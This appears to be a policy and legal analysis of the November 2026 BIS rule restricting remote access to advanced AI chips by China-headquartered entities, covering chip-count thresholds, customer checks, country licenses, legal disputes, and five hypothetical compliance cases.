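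The rule also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's preamble as covering customers from other countries who train AI models for a D:5 company, take part in training them, or provide models to one. So the seller of 1,000 H100s may need a license if a Singapore company rents those chips in Malaysia to build a model ordered by a Shanghai bank. The wording on providing models could reach much further, since a European developer might be "providing" a model to a D:5 company as soon as one Chinese firm subscribes to it. BIS's stated aim was narrower, to stop companies from countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips.

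The control still applies after the chips arrive. Suppose an operator in Johor buys 5,000 H100s to serve Malaysian banks and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a company in Beijing. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, and the operator needs a license for it even if another company imported the chips. Sellers must warn buyers of this requirement when they ship without a license, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

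BIS excluded computing used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that picks the next video on a social media app or suggests products in an online store. BIS said these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Providers may rely on the exclusion only if someone reports the arrangement to BIS and the system does nothing except rank, filter or suggest. Software that writes product descriptions does not qualify, because it generates new content.

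This exclusion matters a great deal to companies like ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations. It is also hard to check, because the same H100s can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and the operator may not notice unless it examines the customer's work. All other uses count toward the threshold, including running a finished chatbot, which BIS's guidance of May 2025 had not covered.

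No license exceptions apply to Section 744.24, but BIS reviews license applications case by case, so it has not committed to refusing them. BIS may also notify a particular company that it needs a license for specified items or customers, without first amending the regulations.

### The threshold in chips

The H100's TPP is 15,832, so the threshold works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

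Covered companies can have 757 H100s at a data center, with an aggregate TPP of 11,984,824. One more chip brings the total to 12,000,656. Since H100s usually come eight to a server, the practical limit is 94 servers, or 752 chips. The National Law Review has made the same calculation for other hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP | Number that exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
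| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

A customer below the threshold can still do serious work. DeepSeek reported that training V3, its 2024 model, took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a GPU-hour being one chip working for one hour. On 757 H100s, the same run would take:

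2,788,000 ÷ 757 ≈ 3,683 hours, or about 153 days

This estimate assumes that an H100 trains at the same speed as an H800. Because the H100 exchanges data faster, the real time might be somewhat shorter. The estimate also assumes that the smaller cluster has enough memory, uses each chip as efficiently as DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 did, and runs day and night without a failure. It leaves out the experiments a developer does before the final run, which can also take a lot of computing.

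The threshold therefore slows the training of a model like V3 but does not prevent it. The rule does not limit how long a rental can last, so the same chips could complete more than two such runs a year. The threshold restricts training of the largest 2026 models much more, since Tan considers even INF Tech's much larger cluster far too small to train one.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, at less than half of the AI Diffusion Rule's yearly limit for small orders. But that limit applied to a buyer's total orders, whoever its customers were. Section 744.24 does not limit how many chips a buyer can have if, for example, all its customers are Malaysian hospitals.

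### Checks on customers and their owners

As elsewhere in the EAR, the "knowledge" that triggers the requirement includes awareness of a high probability, but BIS has made ignorance a much weaker defense. To show that it lacks knowledge, a seller must obtain information about the data center's customer checks and be able to give that information to BIS. Even if Nvidia sells to a server maker that then sells to a data center, someone in the chain has to find out who rents the chips.

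The checks must establish whether persons in Macau or a D:5 country have "direct or indirect ownership or control" of any of the data center's customers. BIS required this because companies might otherwise avoid the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". For example, a Shanghai company might move its AI division into a new Singapore company and give the shares to its founders, who live in China. The new company would have no parent company in Shanghai, but the checks should still reveal who owns it.

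It is less clear what the seller should do with that information. Whether a license is required depends on where the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is located, while the checks cover ownership and control more generally. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include whoever controls a company. The ownership wording also gives no minimum shareholding, so the checks could turn up many companies whose only connection to China is a minor investor.

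If a data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use until the seller resolves the doubt. This could be hard on companies that lease space and electricity to other operators. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that such companies may know little about who ultimately uses the computing. Most operators in Malaysia have also signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. The presumption applies whether an operator withholds its client's name for an ordinary commercial reason or to hide that the client is ByteDance.

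The presumption is still a sensible answer to the problem of intermediaries, because it gives operators a strong reason to ask questions, since those that cannot answer may lose their supply of chips. It is less effective against an operator that lies. A seller with convincing but false records could complete the sale, and BIS would have to uncover the deception later, probably from documents in another country.

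### The timetable for existing rentals

The rule took effect when the Federal Register published it on November 19, 2026. Shipments already on their way could proceed under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and can amend the rule afterward. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers.

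Data centers that were already providing "significant" computing to covered companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date is not enough, so meeting the deadline depends partly on how quickly BIS processes applications. BIS did not define "significant" for this purpose, although it seems to mean more than 12,000,000 TPP.

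### Licenses for five countries

Separately from Section 744.24, BIS now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS said that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there might end up in China. The requirement applies whatever the chips are used for, so a supplier now needs a license even to sell H100s to a Malaysian bank for its own fraud detection.

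BIS also decides these applications case by case. It considers the effect on national security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's export controls, and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. A bank's chances of approval may therefore depend partly on how its government has dealt with smuggling.

Buyers are exempt if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States, provided the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. The report must identify the companies involved, their ultimate parents, any additional end users, and the type, number and TPP of the chips. Microsoft could therefore receive H100s in Malaysia without a country license. But Section 744.24 has no exemption for American operators, so Microsoft would still need authorization to rent more than 757 H100s to Chinese customers.

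The country licenses may restrict rentals more than the threshold does. If BIS bars remote use by Chinese companies as a condition of these licenses, as it usually has for the Middle East, a Malaysian operator could not rent even eight of the newly licensed chips to a Chinese company. Japan is not on the list, so an operator there with a non-Chinese parent needs a license only if its customers or intended use require one.

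The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes. BIS has threatened import restrictions and a lower export control status for governments that tolerate evasion. Holland & Knight also lists a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved companies. BIS's summary names only the other five countries, and chips for the Emirates already needed a license under the 2023 rule, so the exception may be the main change there.

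BIS also tightened its rules on chips that Chinese companies design and have made in foreign factories, which could replace rented Nvidia chips. A factory must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data center chips unless it can show otherwise. BIS removed two ways to rebut this presumption when the designer is from, or has its ultimate parent in, a country subject to chip license requirements. Holland & Knight expects the change to also cause immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers that BIS has not already approved.

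In formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS deleted its control on model weights, and the new rule contains nothing equivalent.

### Whether BIS needed a new law

BIS built Section 744.24 around exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, which ECRA already lets it control. Formally, a company needs the license for the chip or server, and the rental matters only as the intended use of that hardware. Other export controls, such as the 2022 control on supplying Chinese supercomputers, work the same way. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", in a TechCrunch passage reused by The Vanguard USA. BIS could also cite its old license exception for computers, which limited who could use exported machines remotely.

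WilmerHale doubts that ECRA authorizes the whole rule. It says BIS appears to be regulating the service that foreign companies provide, despite its 2009 advice. WilmerHale also points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed a change in the law. Members of Congress described the bill as an expansion of BIS's authority.

BIS's support for the bill is weaker evidence than it appears. Agencies often ask for explicit authority over things they believe they can already do, to protect themselves in court. The bill would also have let BIS control the use of machines inside the United States, which the rule does not cover. The 2009 opinion is not decisive either. It described a service in which the provider sent the user nothing, while Section 744.24 concerns the earlier delivery of hardware to the provider.

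The legal case for the rule depends on what the data center is doing. It is strongest for new shipments, because a company that sends H100s to Malaysia is plainly exporting or reexporting them. It is reasonably strong when an operator starts renting existing chips to a Chinese customer, because the end use changes. It is much weaker for a rental that began before the rule. For example, an operator that has rented 2,000 H100s to the same Chinese company since 2025 can continue the rental without shipping or changing anything.

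WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which prohibition a 90-day license would lift for such an operator. The threat of "future export restrictions" suggests that BIS could avoid this problem by leaving the existing rental alone and denying the operator more chips, which it has clearer power to do.

Companies may find it hard to get a court to decide any of this. ECRA exempts BIS's export control work from most of the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies. A company might have a better chance of raising these arguments when defending against a penalty than when suing to block the rule.

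### Whether the 2023 rule already covered rentals

The second dispute, over shipments made before November 2026, is about the meaning of "for an entity" in Section 744.23, the 2023 control on chips for Chinese companies. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS said that this control "is not, and has never been limited only to" chips that such a company receives. BIS said it also applies when the company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than 50 percent of a data center's computing.

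This test and the new threshold cover different rentals. If a small operator with 100 H100s rents 60 of them to one Chinese company, the rental is far below 12,000,000 TPP but above 50 percent. If an operator with 100,000 H100s rents 10,000 to ByteDance, the rental is only 10 percent of its chips but 13 times the new threshold. The older test also seems to apply to each company separately. Two unrelated Chinese customers with 40 percent each would together use most of the data center, but neither would be its main user.

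BIS's reading has some support. A data center that a supplier builds to fill one Chinese developer's order is in a real sense for that developer. The reading also fits the aim BIS stated in 2023 and the Commerce Department's reference to "existing controls" in 2024, so the idea predates 2026.

But BIS had acted as if the question was still open. In 2023 it asked the public how to regulate customers who rent computing power, and its May 2025 guidance applied only if the seller knew of a link to weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. If the chips in a data center with one main Chinese customer already needed a license regardless of what the seller knew, that condition would have been pointless in that case. The National Law Review notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention supplying computing as a service, and it mocks BIS for announcing that a ban had existed all along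 without anyone noticing. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable".

The 50 percent figure is the hardest part to defend when applied to past conduct. The section's text contains only the phrase "for an entity", and a company reading it in 2024 could not have known that the legal limit fell between 49 and 51 percent. American courts are generally reluctant to uphold penalties for conduct that a regulation did not clearly forbid. BIS would have a better argument where a Chinese company arranged the purchase, because the seller then knew whose order it was filling.

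BIS said that companies that had violated the requirement "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". Disclosure usually reduces the penalty for an export violation, but a company that reports a 2024 sale may seem to accept that the sale was illegal. If it does not report the sale, it risks a larger penalty should BIS's reading prevail.

### Reactions from industry and governments

Earlier in November, Nvidia began requiring that 51 percent of data center operators' business be non-Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. This requirement resembles BIS's reading of Section 744.23, but meeting it does not satisfy Section 744.24. An operator that rents 49 percent of its 1,600 H100s to Chinese companies would meet Nvidia's condition and still provide 784 chips, more than the Section 744.24 threshold allows.

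Malaysia has the most to lose in Southeast Asia, according to CIMB, a Malaysian bank. In the bank's worst case, data centers are disrupted for six months and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction, reducing Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That is modest for an economy that grew 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but the loss would fall heavily on one industry. Data center and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of the year.

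Malaysia's government has been cooperative in public. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani asked Washington to clarify the licensing rules and planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once it answered, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. He played down the effect on the industry, saying Western companies dominate the largest data centers in Malaysia and use them mostly for their own needs.

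Malaysia cannot yet check that claim, at least for Chinese customers. In late November, Johari said his ministry did not have details of operators' customers based in China. The ministry plans to make data centers disclose the chips they hold that are subject to American export controls, and to collect customer information at the same time. The government expects to introduce a wider data center bill in 2027, probably after the 90-day period ends, so operators will have to rely mainly on their own records when they apply to BIS.

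China objected the day after BIS filed the rule. Its Commerce Ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), the Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", its term for American law applied abroad. The complaint about jurisdiction has some force, because a Malaysian company may now need Washington's permission to rent a computer in Malaysia to a customer in China. The United States answers that the computer contains controlled chips, and that BIS has long set conditions on what happens to such goods abroad.

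Neither ministry named a specific countermeasure. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that they made their statements days before President Xi Jinping was due to host President Trump in Shenzhen, and that a trade truce between the two countries was set to expire in January. Beijing therefore had reason to make a firm threat while keeping its options open for the negotiations.

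Economists and analysts interviewed in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI developers and help Chinese chipmakers. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, said it would raise the cost of advanced computing and slow innovation at AI companies, but leave the whole Chinese market to domestic manufacturers. Paul Triolo of the consultancy Albright Stonebridge said that Chinese developers still preferred Nvidia's chips and that domestic manufacturers had not kept up with demand. He thought this could start to change in 2027, after Chinese companies had spent four years developing their own versions of the tools the United States had cut off.

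## What the rules cover in December 2026, worked through five cases

Several US rules may apply to an H100 at once, or almost none, depending on where the hardware is, whether anyone exports an item, who the user and its ultimate parent are, and what the user does with the computing. The five cases below are hypothetical. Unless otherwise noted, the chips are H100s, the operator has no Chinese parent, and the user is not on the Entity List.

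### Renting 5,000 H100s in Malaysia

A Beijing company rents 5,000 H100s from a Malaysian operator to train a language model. The chips have an aggregate TPP of 79,160,000, more than six times the Section 744.24 threshold, and the customer is headquartered in China, which is in Country Group D:5. The exclusion for recommender systems does not cover training a language model. The legal requirements therefore depend mainly on when the chips arrived and when the rental began.

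If the operator orders new chips for this customer, the supplier needs a license under Section 744.24. It also needs one because the chips are going to Malaysia.

If the operator instead reassigns chips it has been renting to other customers, the operator itself must get a license before the Beijing company starts work.

If the rental began before November 19, 2026, the operator has until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, and can apparently keep serving the customer until then. The grace period does not settle whether the original shipment was legal, which under BIS's reading of the 2023 control depends on the size of the data center. The 5,000 chips would be more than half of a site with 8,000 H100s, but a quarter of a site with 20,000. At the smaller site, BIS would say that a supplier who knew about the customer had needed a license all along. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final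 Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) takes the opposite view, that export controls did not bar such remote access before November 2026.

BIS had restated the 2023 control six months earlier, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The guidance clearly applies to a Chinese company that takes delivery of chips abroad, but less clearly to one that rents them from a Malaysian operator. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the guidance did not require legitimate operators to stop using installed chips "until further notice from BIS". The November rule is presumably that notice for operators with large Chinese customers.

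The Beijing company may have a better chance of approval if it rents than if it buys. BIS reviews applications under Section 744.24 case by case. A&O Shearman reports that, under separate regional controls, BIS applies a presumption of denial to most applications for advanced-chip transactions involving D:5 countries.

### The same chips in the United States

Suppose the Beijing company rents the 5,000 H100s from an American cloud company in Virginia instead. It trains the same model with the same amount of computing, but the cloud company probably needs no license.

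Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers (in-country). Chips installed in Virginia have not left the United States, so nobody has exported or reexported them. Renting them to a new Chinese customer might change their end use, but that would not be a transfer (in-country), which the EAR define as a change within the same foreign country. The same change in end use would count as a transfer if the chips were in Malaysia.

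The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) makes this argument and cites BIS's own wording: a note to the section refers to foreign data centers, and the preamble describes facilities located abroad. The phrase "any destination worldwide" does not change the result, because a destination is where an export is going. WilmerHale describes the requirement as covering shipments to "any foreign country", and Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes a control on data centers outside the United States. It does not matter that TSMC made the chips in Taiwan, because their destination was Virginia.

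The 2023 control doesn't apply either, because it also depends on an export, reexport or transfer. The remaining guidance is BIS's older advice that computing services are not exports. Wiley Rein points out that the advice on hosted software holds only if the customer receives no code, license key or controlled technology. A cloud company that supplies only servers and a login should meet that condition. If it also sends a controlled program for the customer to install in Beijing, it has exported the program and may need an export license.

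When training ends, the customer will probably download the model's weights to Beijing. BIS has deleted its control on model weights, so the download does not require a license just because the model is highly capable.

The provision on linked data centers leaves some doubt about whether chips in the United States count toward the threshold. Suppose the cloud company also has a data center in Johor, Malaysia, and runs the two sites as one system. It rents a Chinese customer 600 H100s in Virginia and 200 in Johor. If BIS counts both sites, the total of 800 exceeds the threshold, and the next shipment of chips to Johor needs a license. BIS defines linked data centers by how they share work, which favors counting both, but it repeatedly refers to foreign data centers, which favors leaving Virginia out. Even if BIS counts Virginia, it can restrict only the hardware in Johor or on its way there,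 not the rental of the 600 chips. This too is an inference from the rule's structure.

American cloud companies also have no general duty under the export rules to find out who owns a customer. The identity checks that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in 2024 do not appear to have taken effect. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licenses for rentals like this one, but it had not become law when WilmerHale published its analysis on November 18.

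### A Chinese university renting eight chips

A university in Nanjing rents a server with eight H100s through a reseller. The server's aggregate TPP is 126,656, about 1 percent of the threshold, so the rental would not normally trigger Section 744.24 by itself. The university may not know where the server is, because the reseller might supply capacity from several countries.

If the server is in the United States, the reasoning for the Virginia rental applies. If it is in China, the university is using a domestic data center, but the chips' license may still restrict who can use them. A policy published in January (Federal Register, 2026) requires Chinese buyers of H200-class chips to screen their customers to prevent "unauthorized remote access". Whether the university could rent from such a buyer would depend on whether it was a prohibited party under the license.

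If the server is in a third country, the rental could help take the data center over the threshold. Suppose a data center in Japan already rents 94 eight-chip servers to Chinese companies. The university's server would be the 95th, bringing the total to 12,032,320 TPP, which is over the threshold. Renting through a reseller would not change this, because indirect access also counts. If the reseller is itself a Chinese company, BIS would presumably count all the chips the reseller rents from the data center, not just the eight it passes on to the university.

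This assumes that the rule covers universities, but its wording leaves this unclear. In the summary of the November rule, BIS refers to "companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau", later describes Section 744.24 as covering access "to or for an entity headquartered in" those places, and then returns to "companies". Lawyers' summaries also differ. Morrison Foerster write of companies, while Holland & Knight attribute the phrase "for an entity" to Section 744.24 itself. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also uses "entities", and includes those merely located in China.

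The broader reading, under which universities count, seems more likely. BIS puts universities on the Entity List, so it evidently regards them as entities, and a university can train the same models as a company. But BIS wrote "companies" when it summarized the rule's purpose, and the ultimate-parent test does not fit a public university well. The broader reading is therefore an inference, and data center operators could ask BIS to confirm it before the comment period closes in January.

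The 2023 control, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is clearer on this point because it applies to chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. If an operator with only 12 H100s rents eight to the university, the university uses two-thirds of the computing. On BIS's reading, the supplier would have needed a license if it knew this when it shipped the chips, but a supplier would seldom know that about such a small customer.

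### Deemed exports and fundamental research

A researcher using an American university's supercomputer may get access to software and technical information as well as processor time. Under the deemed-export rule, a document, a conversation or an inspection of equipment can count as a release, but only if it reveals controlled information. Seeing H100 servers through a window, for example, does not show a visitor how to make them.

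The EAR can also control technology for using a machine, but they define "use" narrowly as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. BIS has read this definition as requiring all six. A guide to submitting jobs covers only part of operation. An employee who installs and repairs the servers could receive much more sensitive information than someone who logs in to run calculations.

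The fundamental research exclusion covers research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, provided the researchers have not accepted restrictions on publication for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology and software from such research are outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them, so a professor can share a new simulation method with a Chinese student before publishing it.

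The exclusion does not cover everything that goes into the research. If a chip company gives the professor its confidential design files, those files may remain controlled even if the professor publishes the results. The results can also lose the exclusion if a contract lets a sponsor block publication. ACCESS requires applicants to be prepared to publish, which makes it easier to show that their results qualify but does little to show whether the software they bring does.

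### A collaborator at a listed military university

A professor in Ohio applies for an ACCESS project on an NSF-funded supercomputer in Illinois. She names a collaborator at China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. He would log in from Changsha.

ACCESS has to refuse him because NSF bars anyone associated with an Entity List organization from the machines it funds. This is a funding condition, not an export control. If the center let him use the machines anyway, NSF could act against the center's funding, but BIS could not impose an export penalty for that breach alone.

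Export law alone would probably not stop him from running a job. The supercomputer stays in Illinois, and under BIS's 2009 reasoning, using its processors does not export an item. Naming him on an application exports nothing either. Section 744.24 does not apply because the machine is in the United States. This conclusion is an inference, since BIS wrote its early opinions about commercial cloud services rather than academic supercomputers with listed users.

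Software is a greater risk. Because he is in China, sending him software or technical information is an ordinary export, not a deemed one, and the rules for ordinary exports also cover compiled programs. Because his university is listed, even an everyday commercial program needs a license if it is subject to the EAR. If his account let him copy a commercial simulation package from Illinois to Changsha, the transfer could be an illegal export. Published open-source software would not raise this problem, nor would the professor's own code if it came from fundamental research and she intended to publish it.

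The result could differ on a cluster that the Ohio university bought with its own money and allocates outside ACCESS. NSF's condition on funded machines would not apply, but its separate ban on collaborating with listed organizations could still affect the professor's grants. The university could also refuse the account under its own policies.

### A Chinese doctoral student using a campus cluster

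A Chinese citizen studying for a doctorate in Illinois runs molecular simulations on her university's H100 cluster. She is not a permanent resident and has no ties to a listed institution. She doesn't need an export license to use the cluster, though shipping the same chips to her in Shanghai would require one.

No hardware leaves the country, and running a job reveals no controlled technology. She may write and share code with her adviser, and the results are outside the EAR as long as the work is fundamental research. The size of the cluster does not matter, because Section 744.24 does not cover it.

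Her citizenship becomes relevant if her adviser gives her access to controlled source code or technology. Suppose the adviser uses the cluster to store a company's confidential code for designing advanced chips. Letting her read it could be a deemed export to China, and the university might need a license. The university could avoid this by keeping the files in a directory she cannot open, without changing the rest of her account. Much unpublished technology does not require a license for China.

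If she spends the summer in Shanghai, she can probably keep running jobs. But downloading the code there would be an ordinary export, and even a compiled program might need a license, depending on what it does.

She can also join an ACCESS project, because NSF's conditions depend on her institution. If she were on leave from a job at a listed Chinese university, ACCESS might have to exclude her, even though export law would still let her run the same simulation.

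### Weapons and military-intelligence work

Other restrictions apply when someone knows that the computing will assist weapons work. The EAR require a license to send an item abroad for certain uses in nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programs, regardless of how much computing is involved. A supplier that knew a Chinese laboratory would simulate warheads on eight H100s in Malaysia could therefore need a license, even though Section 744.24 allows Chinese companies far more computing than that.

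If nothing is exported, those rules cover little of what happens in Virginia or Illinois. But Section 744.6 also restricts services by Americans, so the cloud company in Virginia could still need a license if it knew its customer was training a model for nuclear weapons or Chinese military intelligence.

The military-intelligence rules cover the intelligence and reconnaissance organizations of the armed forces, so a military university does not automatically fall under them. The National University of Defense Technology still calls for particular caution because BIS listed it over suspected nuclear explosive activities. An American professor who arranged computing for a nuclear physicist there would have trouble claiming to be unaware of the risk, although the listing would not prove what a particular calculation was for. The fundamental-research exclusion might not protect the professor,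 because it removes information from the EAR while Section 744.6 restricts services. This is an inference from reading the two provisions together.

### The five cases compared

The table assumes that nobody involved knows of a weapons or military-intelligence use.

| Case | Governing rule | Result in December 2026 | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI company renting 5,000 H100s in Malaysia | Section 744.24, the Malaysian license requirement for new chips, and possibly the 2023 control | New shipments and new rentals need a license; operators of existing rentals have until February 17, 2027, to get one | Whether BIS can penalize shipments made before the November rule |
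| The same company renting them in the United States | BIS's advice that computing services are not exports | Probably no license needed (inference) | Whether the chips count toward the total at a linked foreign data center |
| Chinese university renting eight chips through a reseller | Section 744.24 in a third country; license conditions if the chips are in China | Normally no license needed in a third country, unless the rental takes the data center's total over the threshold | Whether "companies" includes universities, and where the server is |
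| Researcher at a listed military university named on an ACCESS allocation | NSF's funding conditions for the account; the Entity List for software and technology | ACCESS must refuse access; export law alone would probably allow a job (inference) | How BIS would treat a listed user of an academic machine |
| Chinese doctoral student using a US campus cluster | The deemed-export rule and the exclusion for fundamental research | Can run jobs without a license; may need one to receive controlled technology or source code | Whether particular files are controlled, and whether past ties make her "associated with" a listed institution |
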